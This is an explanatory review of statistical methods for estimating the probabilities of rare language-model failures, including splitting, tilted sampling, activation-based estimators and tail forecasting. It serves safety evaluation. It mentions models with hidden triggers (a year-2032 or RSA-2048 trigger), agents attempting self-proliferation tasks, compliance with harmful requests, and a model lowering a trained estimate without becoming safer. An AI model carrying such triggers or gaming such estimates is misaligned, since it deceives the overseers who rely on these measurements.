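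Twist functions are hardest to learn for rare events, where they are most needed. When the target outputs are unlikely under the original model, the training signal is sparse and uninformative, according to *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. The paper proposes refining the model repeatedly to make those outputs less rare. An evaluator who wants a probability under the original model would then have to reweight the samples to correct for the refinement.

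Liu and colleagues use weighted ensemble, a method from simulations of how proteins bind that requires no training. It starts *N* answers, called walkers, each with weight 1/*N*, and always draws tokens from the original model. At each checkpoint, it sorts the partial answers into groups and gives every occupied group about the same number of walkers. To do this, it resamples the walkers within each group at random, in proportion to their weights, so that some are copied and others dropped. It then divides the group's total weight equally among the resulting walkers. The final estimate of the event's probability is the total weight of the answers that show the event.

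Suppose that 10 of 1,000 walkers land in a promising group and the other 990 in a second group. After resampling, each group has 500 walkers. Each walker in the promising group now has weight 2 × 10⁻⁵, and each one in the other group has about 2 × 10⁻³. If one in 1,000 walkers from the promising group reaches the event, the event has probability 10⁻⁵, and the run will average 0.5 hits, compared with 0.01 for direct sampling. The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, because resampling never changes a group's total weight.

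The grouping does affect the variance. Liu and colleagues show that each checkpoint adds, for every group, a term

(π²/α) · (*U* + *V*),

where π is the group's probability under the model and α is its share of the walkers. *V* measures how much the beginnings within a group differ in their chance of reaching the event, and *U* how much that chance will still change before the next checkpoint. (The starting point contributes a *U* term as well.) Good groups contain beginnings with similar prospects, so *V* is small. Random groups leave *V* large, and the resampling then only adds noise.

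### Two tests of the text methods

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on a small story-writing model. The rare event was a story that a classifier rated as toxic, which occurred 13 times in about a million direct rollouts, a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. They ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. The gain is the number of direct samples needed to match the variance of one sample from the method. Liu and colleagues give no gain for the last two methods in the table, so those values were calculated with the formula that reproduces their other figures.

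| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs returning zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by activations, then by score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% | 2.16 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 13% | 0.47 |
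| Angell and colleagues' estimator | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 11% | 0.63 |

Guiding the walkers by the toxicity score alone did worse than direct sampling. A story that will turn toxic usually starts like any other, so early scores separate the walkers poorly. Clustering the beginnings by the model's internal activations, then switching to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint, worked best. The gain was only a factor of about 2, and it fell to 1.01 when the activations came from a different layer and token.

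Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by how close their average estimates come to the reference, with errors from 1% to 73%. Most of that ranking is noise. For the best version in the table, a single run typically missed by about 160%, so the average of 40 runs is uncertain by about 25%. The reference is based on only 13 hits, so it is uncertain by 28%. The reduction in variance and the number of runs that return zero are better evidence of how the methods compare. Direct sampling with the same budget would return zero in about 84% of runs.

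The effective sample size of about 750 for the best version was misleading. It would mean an error of around 4% if the hits were independent, but the hits in one run descend from a few early partial outputs. If an unusually promising one happens to survive, hundreds of its copies reach the event together, and that run's estimate is far too high.

Liu and colleagues also ran these methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same three harmful requests and sample budget as in their re-run of Angell and colleagues' estimator. The table shows the error of each average estimate beside the standard error of direct sampling with the same number of samples.

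| Type of request | Direct rate | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Weighted ensemble, score only | Weighted ensemble, activations then score | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 54% | 32% | 14% | 9% |
| Harassment | 3.79% | 79% | 46% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 100% | 61% | 26% | 28% |

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo never produced a harmful answer to the request about illegal goods, so its estimate was zero. The best weighted ensemble beat the other two methods but not plain counting. It raised the hit rate only slightly for disinformation, from 2.59% to 2.90%, and lowered it for harassment. In the story task, the hit rate had risen from about one in 80,000 to 77%. A likely reason for the difference is that the model's first few words determine whether it refuses. Splitting can copy a compliant opening once one has appeared, but it can't make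 one appear more often.

Weighted ensemble has an advantage when the evaluator later changes the definition of the event. In the experiment that widened the definition of a toxic story, the best weighted ensemble's errors stayed below 3%, while Angell and colleagues' estimator was off by 58%. In August 2026, four of the five researchers had published a proposal-based method called adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which the comparisons in the two tables don't include.

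### Tilting finished answers by degrees

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, work with finished answers and use no thresholds. They sample from a tilted distribution in which an answer's probability is proportional to

*p*(*x*) · exp(*βS*(*x*)),

and raise the strength *β* step by step. (They write the exponent with the opposite sign.) Each step of their random walk cuts the current answer at a random position and has the model write a new ending. If the new answer's score is *S*′, the walk accepts it with probability min(1, exp(*β*(*S*′ − *S*))). The model's own probabilities cancel because the model also wrote the replacement. An evaluator therefore needs only the text, not the logits, and could run the method through a commercial interface that lets callers continue a partly written answer.

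Recovering a probability under the original model requires the normalizing constant *Z*(*β*), the average of exp(*βS*) over ordinary answers. At large *β*, a few very rare answers dominate this average, so it can't be estimated from ordinary samples. But the ratio of two neighbouring constants, *Z*(*β*₂)/*Z*(*β*₁), is the average of exp((*β*₂ − *β*₁)*S*) over samples drawn at *β*₁, which is easy to estimate if the two distributions overlap. Multiplying the ratios gives *Z*(*β*), much as multiplying the shares gives the probability in splitting. Dorman and colleagues use a standard procedure from computational chemistry that solves for all the constants together.

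Their test used a TinyStories model with eight million parameters and the prompt "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc". Since the model learned from simple children's stories, hard-to-read text counts as unwanted behaviour. The score was the automated readability index:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

A value of 1 corresponds to text for five- or six-year-olds and 14 to text for university students. Dorman and colleagues ran the walk at ten strengths in each direction, with 40,000 steps per strength in each chain. The walk and 200,000 ordinary answers together used a little over 400 million tokens, about as many as were used by the 4.2 million direct samples they compared it with.

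The direct samples covered only the range of readability scores found in the training stories. The tilted samples went well beyond that range, and the reconstructed distribution extended to densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could measure. Direct counts cannot confirm those values, so Dorman and colleagues checked for internal consistency by comparing results from the first half of each chain with results from the whole chain. In the far tails, some estimates changed by almost their full value. Dorman and colleagues conclude that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

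The strongly tilted walks often got stuck on repetitive text, such as a character's name followed by dozens of repetitions of "ru". New endings would almost certainly score lower, so the walks kept rejecting them. Dorman and colleagues discarded samples from tilt strengths at which parallel chains disagreed. They suggest letting chains at different strengths exchange answers to help them get unstuck.

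Early words are especially hard to change. A random cut replaces the fifth token of a 100-token answer only about one time in 20, and doing so also discards nearly everything that gave the answer its high score. The walk therefore explores endings much better than openings, a serious weakness when studying refusals.

Dorman and colleagues also warn that tilting towards a yes-or-no event doesn't work, because the distribution can't shift gradually towards it. For unsafe text, they propose tilting towards a stand-in, such as the number of words that suggest harm.

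### Milestones and expert help for agents

When a model acts as an agent, working through a task in many actions, the intermediate stages can be parts of the task, or milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes how Phuong and colleagues (2024) used milestones to estimate low success rates on self-proliferation tasks. The researchers prepared the state of the task at the start of each milestone, ran the agent from there ten times, and combined the results into an upper limit on the chance that one complete attempt would succeed.

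The task "Implement paper" had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone, and Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit below one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task. Forty failures on the whole task would have given a limit of only about one in 11. The milestone method gives a lower limit because it multiplies the success rates of the four milestones. Phuong and colleagues started from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely. After ten failures, the average estimate for each milestone is 1/12, and multiplying the four estimates gives about one in 21,000. The reported limit is higher because it is the upper end of a 97.5% credible interval.

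Højmark and colleagues (2024) compared milestone estimates with measured success rates and found that the method can underestimate them. Splitting is unbiased in the ideal case because it continues from states that its own samples reached. The milestone method instead continues from a state that someone has prepared, which can lower the estimate in two ways.

Multiplying milestone rates underestimates the agent's success rate if the agent has a route that skips a milestone. Suppose the measured rates for three milestones are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the product is 1%. If the agent also solves the task 2% of the time by a method that never passes through the prepared states, its true rate is 3%.

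Success at one stage can also predict success at the next. Suppose half of all attempts begin with a good plan and pass each of two milestones 40% of the time, while the rest always fail. The overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.4² = 8%. If the second stage instead starts from a prepared state, and attempts there again have an even chance of beginning with a good plan, the agent passes each milestone 20% of the time and the product is only 4%. Splitting would give 8% on average, since only attempts with good plans survive to be copied.

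A prepared state can also be tidier than anything the agent would produce, which raises the estimate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* assumes that prepared states match naturally reached ones, and its recalculation of the Gemini result is valid only if they do.

In Phuong and colleagues' other method, expert best-of-*N*, the agent proposes several possible next actions and a human expert picks the best. The estimate must then be reduced to account for this help. If the expert chooses from ten options at each of five decisions, a correction of 1/10 per decision gives 10⁻⁵. That is right only if exactly one option in ten would have worked each time. If three would have worked, the agent's probability of succeeding alone would be 0.3⁵, or about 2.4 × 10⁻³, which is 243 times higher. Højmark and colleagues found that this method also underestimated the measured rates.

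## Estimating from internal activations without finding an example

The methods described so far all need examples of the event, and searching may not be able to find some failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a chosen result. A search for an input that makes the model output a particular hash would therefore fail, and the estimated probability would be zero.

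Yet the probability is easy to estimate. The function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output behaves like 256 coin tosses, so a random text gives any particular output with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. By the same reasoning, a hash should begin with 20 zeros about once in a million texts and with 40 zeros about once in a trillion. A computer can confirm the first figure with a few million trials. We can estimate the second from how the function works, without finding such a text.

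Activation methods apply this idea to language models. The evaluator runs the model on ordinary prompts, records its internal activations, fits a simple distribution to them, and calculates the event's probability under that distribution. None of the prompts has to produce the event.

### The presumption of independence

If an event requires several things to happen together, the simplest way to estimate its probability is to multiply their probabilities. This relies on the presumption of independence, which means treating the things as independent unless the evaluator knows a reason why they aren't.

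Hilton applies this approach to his example of a model that misbehaves once it detects that the year is 2032. Suppose three neurons (single units in the network) each respond to one clue to the date, such as the president's name, and the model misbehaves only if all three fire. The evaluator may be unable to write a prompt that makes all three fire, but can randomize names and other details until each neuron fires now and then. If each fires on 1% of the prompts, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 firings of each neuron and probably no prompt on which all three fire. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶ for the probability that all three fire, and the evaluator can see from the network's structure which combination to train away.

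Mathematicians reason this way about questions they can't settle by proof. Wu's thesis gives the example of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Among the numbers up to *N*, about one in ln *N* is prime. Treating "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" as independent gives roughly *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs. This estimate grows without limit as *N* increases, so there should be infinitely many pairs. Mathematicians strongly believe this, though nobody has proved it.

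The estimate can also be very wrong, as another of Wu's examples shows. A completed Sudoku grid must satisfy 27 constraints, because each row, column and 3 × 3 block must contain every digit once. Treating all 27 as independent gives an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ valid grids. Starting from grids with correct blocks and treating the 18 row and column constraints as independent gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

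Most of that error arises because the three rows in a band of three neighbouring blocks are not independent, since if two are correct, the third must be too. Counting each of the six bands (three across and three down) exactly, and treating only the bands as independent, gives 6.66 × 10²¹, which is within 0.3% of the truth. Presuming independence can therefore give an estimate that is off by 17 orders of magnitude or almost exact, depending on whether the estimate accounts for the important dependence.

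### Gaussian Logit Difference

Wu and Hilton's simplest activation method looks at one number per prompt:

Δ = (logit of the target token) − (highest logit of any other token).

The model outputs the target token when Δ is above zero. Gaussian Logit Difference runs the model on 65,536 prompts and calculates the mean and standard deviation of Δ. Its estimate is the probability that a normally distributed variable with that mean and standard deviation exceeds zero. If the mean is −10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is five standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

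The estimate is difficult because the prompts show the shape of the distribution only out to about four standard deviations, and the event lies further out. Sampling noise is not the problem, since a far smaller sample would be enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation accurately. The estimate is also very sensitive to the curve, and would be almost ten times higher if the standard deviation were 2.2 instead of 2. Hilton says his team first modelled the logits as normal and found that the curve that fitted the bulk of the distribution did not fit its tails.

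For the benchmark, Wu and Hilton replaced the exact normal probability with a formula of similar shape with four adjustable constants, which they fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. Even after this fitting, the method barely beat guessing the same probability for every token.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

The attempt with normal distributions did leave something useful. According to Hilton, most of its benefit came from the way it split the logits into two parts that could be treated separately. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) keeps the split and drops the normal curve:

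1. Run the model on *n* random prompts. For each one, store the activation just before the final step, which in the benchmark models is a list of 512 numbers. The final step is a linear map that turns it into 48,262 logits.
2. Whiten the activations. This means subtracting their mean and applying a linear transformation, after which every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
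3. Choose a direction *d*. QLD uses the direction of the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target token. If the activations were normally distributed, this would be the most likely activation to produce that token.
4. Split each whitened activation into a part *a* along *d* and a remainder *b*.
5. Combine every *a* with every *b*, including parts from different prompts, and report the share of the *n*² combinations that would produce the target token.

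With *n* = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 prompts there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations, so the smallest nonzero estimate is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The program doesn't have to build them all, because for any given *b*, the values of *a* that produce the target token form a single interval. It sorts the *a* values once, then uses a binary search to count how many fall inside the interval for each *b*.

Suppose the target token appears only when *a* and *b* are both unusually high, and each is high on one prompt in 1,000. If they are independent, the event has probability 10⁻⁶. Among 65,536 prompts, about 66 have a high *a* and about 66 have a high *b*, probably with no overlap. Pairing every sampled *a* with every sampled *b* gives about 4,300 pairs in which both are high, out of 4.3 billion. This gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of about 17%. Direct sampling would need about 33 million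 prompts for the same relative error.

The method fails when the parts depend on each other, because whitening removes correlation but not other kinds of dependence. In the table, the rates stay at one in 1,000 and only the relationship between the two parts changes.

| Relation between high *a* and high *b* | Correlation between the two conditions | True probability | QLD estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
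| Independent | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| High *b* ten times as likely when *a* is high | 0.009 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Never high together | −0.001 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

The correlations are tiny, and in all three cases a sample of 65,536 prompts would most likely contain no prompt with both parts high. The evaluator therefore can't determine from the stored activations which row applies.

Parulekar and Liu point out that a few dimensions of language-model activations have far more extreme values than the rest, and that this structure can survive whitening. In their tests, this structure led mainly to overestimates, which were largest for the rarest tokens.

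Recombination also helps less if the outcome depends mostly on one part. Wu and Hilton calculate how many samples QLD needs to reliably get a positive estimate when both parts are normally distributed. For an event of probability 10⁻⁸, their formula gives about 10,000 samples if *a* and *b* contribute equally, about 28,000 if *b* counts twice as much as *a*, and 100 million if only one of them matters, the same as direct sampling. Since *a* has one dimension and *b* has 511, the outcome would depend almost entirely on *b* for almost any direction chosen at random, so step 3 searches for a direction that gives *a* more influence.

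A larger sample should reduce the error from an uneven split but not the error from wrongly assuming independence. When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more than 65,536 samples, it improved, then levelled off while still worse than importance sampling. They conclude that the independence assumption is what limits QLD.

### GA-AMLS: splitting among activations

Parulekar and Liu start from the same stored activations but use Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of easier levels, and GA-AMLS applies it to activations instead of prompts. Activations, unlike text, can change by tiny amounts, and Δ rises smoothly towards zero, so Δ can serve as the score.

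The method needs a probability distribution over activations. GA-AMLS whitens 65,536 stored activations and treats each whitened coordinate as an independent draw from a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. This distribution is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than the normal distribution. A value more than five units from zero has a probability of about 0.4%, compared with less than one in a million under a standard normal.

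The splitting starts from 2,000 of the stored activations and sets each level at the 60th percentile of their scores, so about 40% survive each time. Between levels, every copy takes 900 small random steps. Each step moves a copy from *u* to *u* + *hg* + √(2*h*)·*ξ*, where *ξ* is random noise, *h* sets the step size and *g* points towards more probable activations. The program rejects any step that takes Δ below the level and applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule to the rest.

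The levels push the population towards the target token, while *g* pulls it back towards typical activations. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels and therefore about 41 million moves, each of which requires calculating all 48,262 logits. On the 2-layer model, GA-AMLS took 408 seconds per target token, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD and 72 and 132 seconds for the two importance samplers.

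GA-AMLS still treats the 512 coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this, and argue that their version at least makes the assumption explicit and easy to replace. They also tested how much it matters, using 12 target tokens on the hexadecimal prompts, where the method did worst. None of the 12 estimates was at least a thousand times too low with three degrees of freedom, but one was with five, six were with ten, and 11 were with a normal distribution. Letting all the coordinates share a common tail, so that extreme values tend to occur together, removed the one bad estimate at five degrees of freedom, though that is a difference of a single token.

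The random walk seems to work well. The program accepts about 57% of the steps, as intended, and the scores stop depending on earlier values within 9 to 13 steps, far fewer than the 900 available. Parulekar and Liu therefore attribute the worst underestimates to the fitted distribution. This check covers only the score, so it could miss a walk that moves freely within one region of activations but never reaches another.

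Even a perfect walk would estimate the probability under the fitted distribution, and some of the activations it visits may not correspond to any prompt. QLD's recombined activations have the same problem.

### How the methods rank

In Wu and Hilton's results, the methods rank clearly by average loss (lower is better). The last two rows are their importance samplers, which search over prompts.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
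|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD beat both importance samplers in only one of the 24 combinations of model and prompt type, the 1-layer model on Spanish prompts. Its lead over the constant guess also shrank as the models grew, from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four.

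These scores are for each method's estimates after they have been rescaled using known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu instead scored the raw estimates, once with equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates by the same factor, and once with heavier penalties for underestimates.

| Method | Equal penalties: 1 / 2 / 4 layers | Underestimates cost more: 1 / 2 / 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
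| ITGIS | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 7.9 / 2,017 / 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

The importance samplers come last because they often return exactly zero. When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS would clearly lead on the 2-layer model if not for the hexadecimal prompts. QLD's overestimates help its score when underestimates are penalized more heavily.

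The bug that Parulekar and Liu fixed in QLD was in the step that looks for the shortest vector producing the target token. Wu and Hilton had reported minor bugs in that step and expected them to make no difference. The originally reported gap between QLD and importance sampling may therefore be somewhat too large.

All of the raw estimates are poor in absolute terms. Every target has a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so always guessing 10⁻⁷ would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. Under equal penalties, the average loss of this constant guess could not exceed 16.2, which is below the best figure in the table. The comparison is unfair to the methods because an evaluator in real use would not know the range in advance, but it shows how large their errors are. Parulekar and Liu did not include a constant guess among their baselines.

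Repeating a run does not reveal these errors, because the estimate for a given token is wrong by nearly the same amount each time. Parulekar and Liu ran both activation methods five times on each of 264 targets, and variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance of the errors.

The ranking covers only events defined by a single next token, because QLD and GA-AMLS both need a region of the final activation space that corresponds to the event. A harmful answer of several hundred words has no such region. For whole responses, the methods to compare are importance sampling, splitting and logit extrapolation.

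### Networks with random weights

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied a simpler problem, in which a particular network's average output could be estimated from its weights without any samples. The networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain neural networks that alternate weighted sums with a simple non-linear function. They had random, untrained weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

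Their algorithm, cumulant propagation, tracks a summary of the activations from layer to layer. The summary starts with means and covariances, the first two orders of quantities called cumulants. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The algorithm can use the weights to calculate exactly how a weighted sum changes the cumulants, but it has to approximate the non-linear function with a series of polynomials. In the simplest case, where the function replaces negative numbers with zero and its input is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, calculus gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without any sampling.

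The algorithm keeps the cumulants up to a chosen order, with a few corrections, and treats nearly all higher-order cumulants as zero. This again assumes that untracked dependence doesn't matter, which is nearly true in a wide random network. Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of fixed depth, under some conditions, their best version reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width.

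In experiments at width 256, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on rare events by estimating how often an output neuron's input exceeds 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, its relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities down to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the low end of that range, direct sampling would need roughly six million samples to do as well. The algorithm outperformed every baseline down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

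### The dispute over worst-case guarantees

The Alignment Research Center, where work on these methods began, hopes to use them for training as well as forecasting, to make catastrophic behaviour extremely unlikely even on inputs that nobody thought to test. Its best argument is that adversarial training, including training against an importance-sampling estimate, only corrects behaviour that someone finds. QLD doesn't correspond to any method of searching for bad inputs, so training a model to lower that kind of estimate could remove a failure that no search would find. Wu and colleagues describe how this might work for an event so rare that it never occurs during training. Sampling would provide no training signal about the event, but an estimate calculated from the weights still would.

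This approach is motivated by a conjecture that Hilton calls the matching sampling principle. For any quantity that random sampling can estimate, there should be an algorithm that estimates it equally well by reasoning from the structure of the system. The argument is that sampling searches blindly, so a search that uses the structure should do no worse. But someone can hide a trigger in a network so well that nobody can efficiently detect it, so the algorithm may need extra information to find it, such as a record of how training produced the weights.

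The evidence for trained models is limited, as both papers acknowledge. Hilton says the importance samplers still perform better and that his team has not shown that the principle holds in realistic transformers. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy a random one, and found this slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect the guarantees stop holding once training has changed the weights. On a toy task in Wu's thesis, however, training small networks on a calculated estimate of their accuracy often worked better than training on the standard loss.

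A former researcher who spent a year at the Center calls the language-model experiments a negative result for the agenda, because the method that came from the Center's ideas performed worse than the baseline. He adds that these were first experiments and are not conclusive. His stronger objections would apply even to a much better estimator.

One of them is that some of the dependence lies in the world and not in the network. Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts with three properties at once, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying the three frequencies gives an estimate of 8 × 10⁻¹². But if a tenth of the prompts with each property have all three, the true rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, 2.5 million times higher. The sample would probably not contain such a prompt, and if the weights don't reflect the correlation, no analysis of them will reveal it. The Center answers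 that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model "knows", meaning the correlations its weights encode. The former member says he never managed to work out exactly what that standard means. He also doubts that models encode how often users will set off their odd behaviours. If they don't, meeting the standard would not give a usable forecast of real failures.

Another objection is that the chosen prompts may almost never include the trigger. A deceptive model could misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Those factors have practically no chance of appearing in any distribution of prompts that an evaluator can write down. A perfect estimator would correctly report a probability close to zero, and training to lower it further would leave the trigger in place. Hilton suggests that an algorithm might be able to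 work from a description of such inputs, such as "all inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros", without the evaluator having to produce one, but there is no method for this yet.

He also thinks the goal is too distant. To be useful, the estimates would have to cover long responses, including ones in which the model searches the web, and a model can reach a given bad sentence by a huge number of unlikely paths. Hilton accepts that the method must eventually handle sampled text and outside tools, and calls the goal "scarily ambitious".

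The two sides are closer on a smaller claim. The former member thinks a rough estimate, made with much simpler tools than the Center has in mind, could still be useful as a number to push down during training, even if nobody could trust it as a probability. The estimate would not have to be accurate for this, but it would have to fall because the behaviour had become rarer. A model trained against QLD could instead lower its score by changing how *a* and *b* depend on each other, while the target token stays just as likely.

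The Center's best evidence comes from random networks, but independence is easiest to justify in those networks because their weights have no learned structure. Training creates structure like the three date-checking neurons, and an estimator has to find that structure before it can multiply the right numbers. Wu and colleagues propose separating a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave the details to future work.

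## Forecasting a large number of queries from the tail of a small sample

Users send far more prompts than a test contains, so a test will mostly miss the prompts most likely to produce the event, even if the developer can measure the elicitation probability of any single prompt. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate how high the missing prompts' probabilities are from how steeply the probabilities rise among the worst prompts in the sample.

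### The Gumbel-tail method

An ordinary test treats two refused prompts as equal, even if one has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the other 10⁻⁹. The Gumbel-tail method uses the difference:

1. Draw *m* prompts from the distribution that users' prompts will follow, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each one, by repeated sampling or by something cheaper such as importance sampling.
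2. Turn each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the logarithm of its rank fraction. In a sample of 1,000, that is ln(1/1,000) for the highest score, ln(2/1,000) for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points by least squares.
5. Extend the line to rank fractions smaller than any in the sample.

The rank fraction estimates *S*(ψ), the share of all prompts that score above ψ. The fitted line is

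ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative. To find *Q*(*n*), the elicitation probability that a fraction 1/*n* of prompts exceeds, set *S* to 1/*n*, which gives −ln *n* = *a*ψ + *b*, and solve:

ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The last line of the paper's derivation has ln *n* − *b* instead. This is a sign error, since it contradicts both the line above it and the example below.

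Each tenfold increase in *n* divides −ln *Q*(*n*) by the same constant, so the forecast rises towards 1 but never exceeds it. The method requires only a pool of prompts with a measured probability for each, so the prompts could also be a model's training environments.

### A worked example

Suppose that the top 1% of prompts reach an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% reach 10⁻⁴. The two scores are −2.63 and −2.22, and the logarithms of the two fractions are −4.61 and −6.91. The line through these points has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.5. For *n* = 10,000 it gives

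ψ = −(9.21 − 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.81, so *Q* = exp(−exp(1.81)) = 0.0022.

With the misprinted sign, the formula would put the top 1% of prompts at 0.986, although their measured value was 10⁻⁶.

In this example, −ln *p* fell from 13.8 to 9.21, and each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts again multiplies it by two thirds. That gives a probability of 0.017 for the worst of 100,000 prompts and 0.065 for the worst of a million. A model that looked safe on 1,000 prompts would have a prompt among the million that works about once in 15 tries.

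The forecast depends heavily on the highest measurements. In the table, only the value for the top 0.1% changes.

| Top 0.1% reach | Worst of 10,000 | Worst of 100,000 | Worst of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.00007 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0022 | 0.017 | 0.065 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.032 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

In a sample of 1,000 prompts, the top 0.1% is a single prompt, so which row applies can depend on whether one unusual prompt was sampled.

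Using ten points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Even if the scores follow a straight line exactly, the gaps between ten ordered scores give only nine independent measurements of how fast the scores rise, so the best unbiased estimate of that rate has a relative error of about 1/√9, or a third. In the example, if the top 1% stays at 10⁻⁶, raising the rate by a third moves the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 0.017 to 0.065, and lowering it by a third moves the forecast to 0.0022. For a million prompts, the same changes move the forecast from 0.065 to 0.20 and 0.009, respectively.

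The worst prompt among *n* also depends partly on chance, and no forecasting method can remove this variation. Even if the line in the example were known exactly, the worst of 10,000 new prompts would have an elicitation probability between about 0.0004 and 0.04 in 95% of samples.

Measurement error biases the forecast upward, because the method selects the highest estimates. If 1,000 prompts all have a true probability of 0.001 and each gets 100 rollouts, about five will show two or more hits and so appear to have a probability of at least 0.02. The rest of the top ten will show one hit, or 0.01. A line through those ten points would predict prompts with even higher probabilities in a larger sample, although every prompt has the same true probability.

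### What extreme value theory supports

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of *n* independent draws, shifted and rescaled by amounts that depend on *n*. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum converges as *n* grows, the limit is one of three types. It is Gumbel for distributions whose tails decay roughly exponentially, Fréchet for those with heavier tails, and Weibull for those with a finite upper bound.

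The straight line is right only for a Gumbel tail. The extended line would be too low for a Fréchet tail and too high for a Weibull tail. With a Weibull tail, even if no prompt could push a model's elicitation probability above 1%, the line would still rise past 1% towards certainty.

Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type by analogy. As developers use more computation to train a language model, the logarithm of its average error falls linearly with the logarithm of the computation. Trying more prompts is also a kind of optimization, so the highest score might rise linearly with ln *n*. The analogy is a reason to try the method but doesn't prove that it works, and they list testing the fit of all three types as future work.

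Even for a distribution of the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the survival function may not stay straight over several orders of magnitude. The normal distribution is of this type, but the logarithm of its survival function bends steadily downwards. The baseline in the experiments, which Jones and colleagues call log-normal, assumes that the scores ψ are normally distributed. The theory is therefore consistent with both the line and the baseline, and we need experiments to choose between them. In the worked example, a normal curve through the same two points gives 0.0014 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, fairly close to the line's 0.0022. At a million prompts, the curve gives 0.022 and the line gives 0.065.

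The theorem also assumes a very large sample. With 100 prompts, the ten highest scores represent the top tenth of the distribution, which may not behave like its tail.

### Three measures of deployment risk

A forecast of *Q*(*n*) can answer different questions about a deployment, and Jones and colleagues define three.

*Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* prompts that users send, and *Q*(*n*) is its forecast. This risk matters when an attacker who finds a good prompt can reuse it.

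*Behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts that produce the event fairly reliably, meaning with an elicitation probability above a threshold τ. Its forecast is 1/*n*′, where *n*′ is the value at which *Q*(*n*′) = τ. In the worked example, the forecast is one prompt in 2.6 million for τ = 0.1 and one in 2.4 billion for τ = 0.5.

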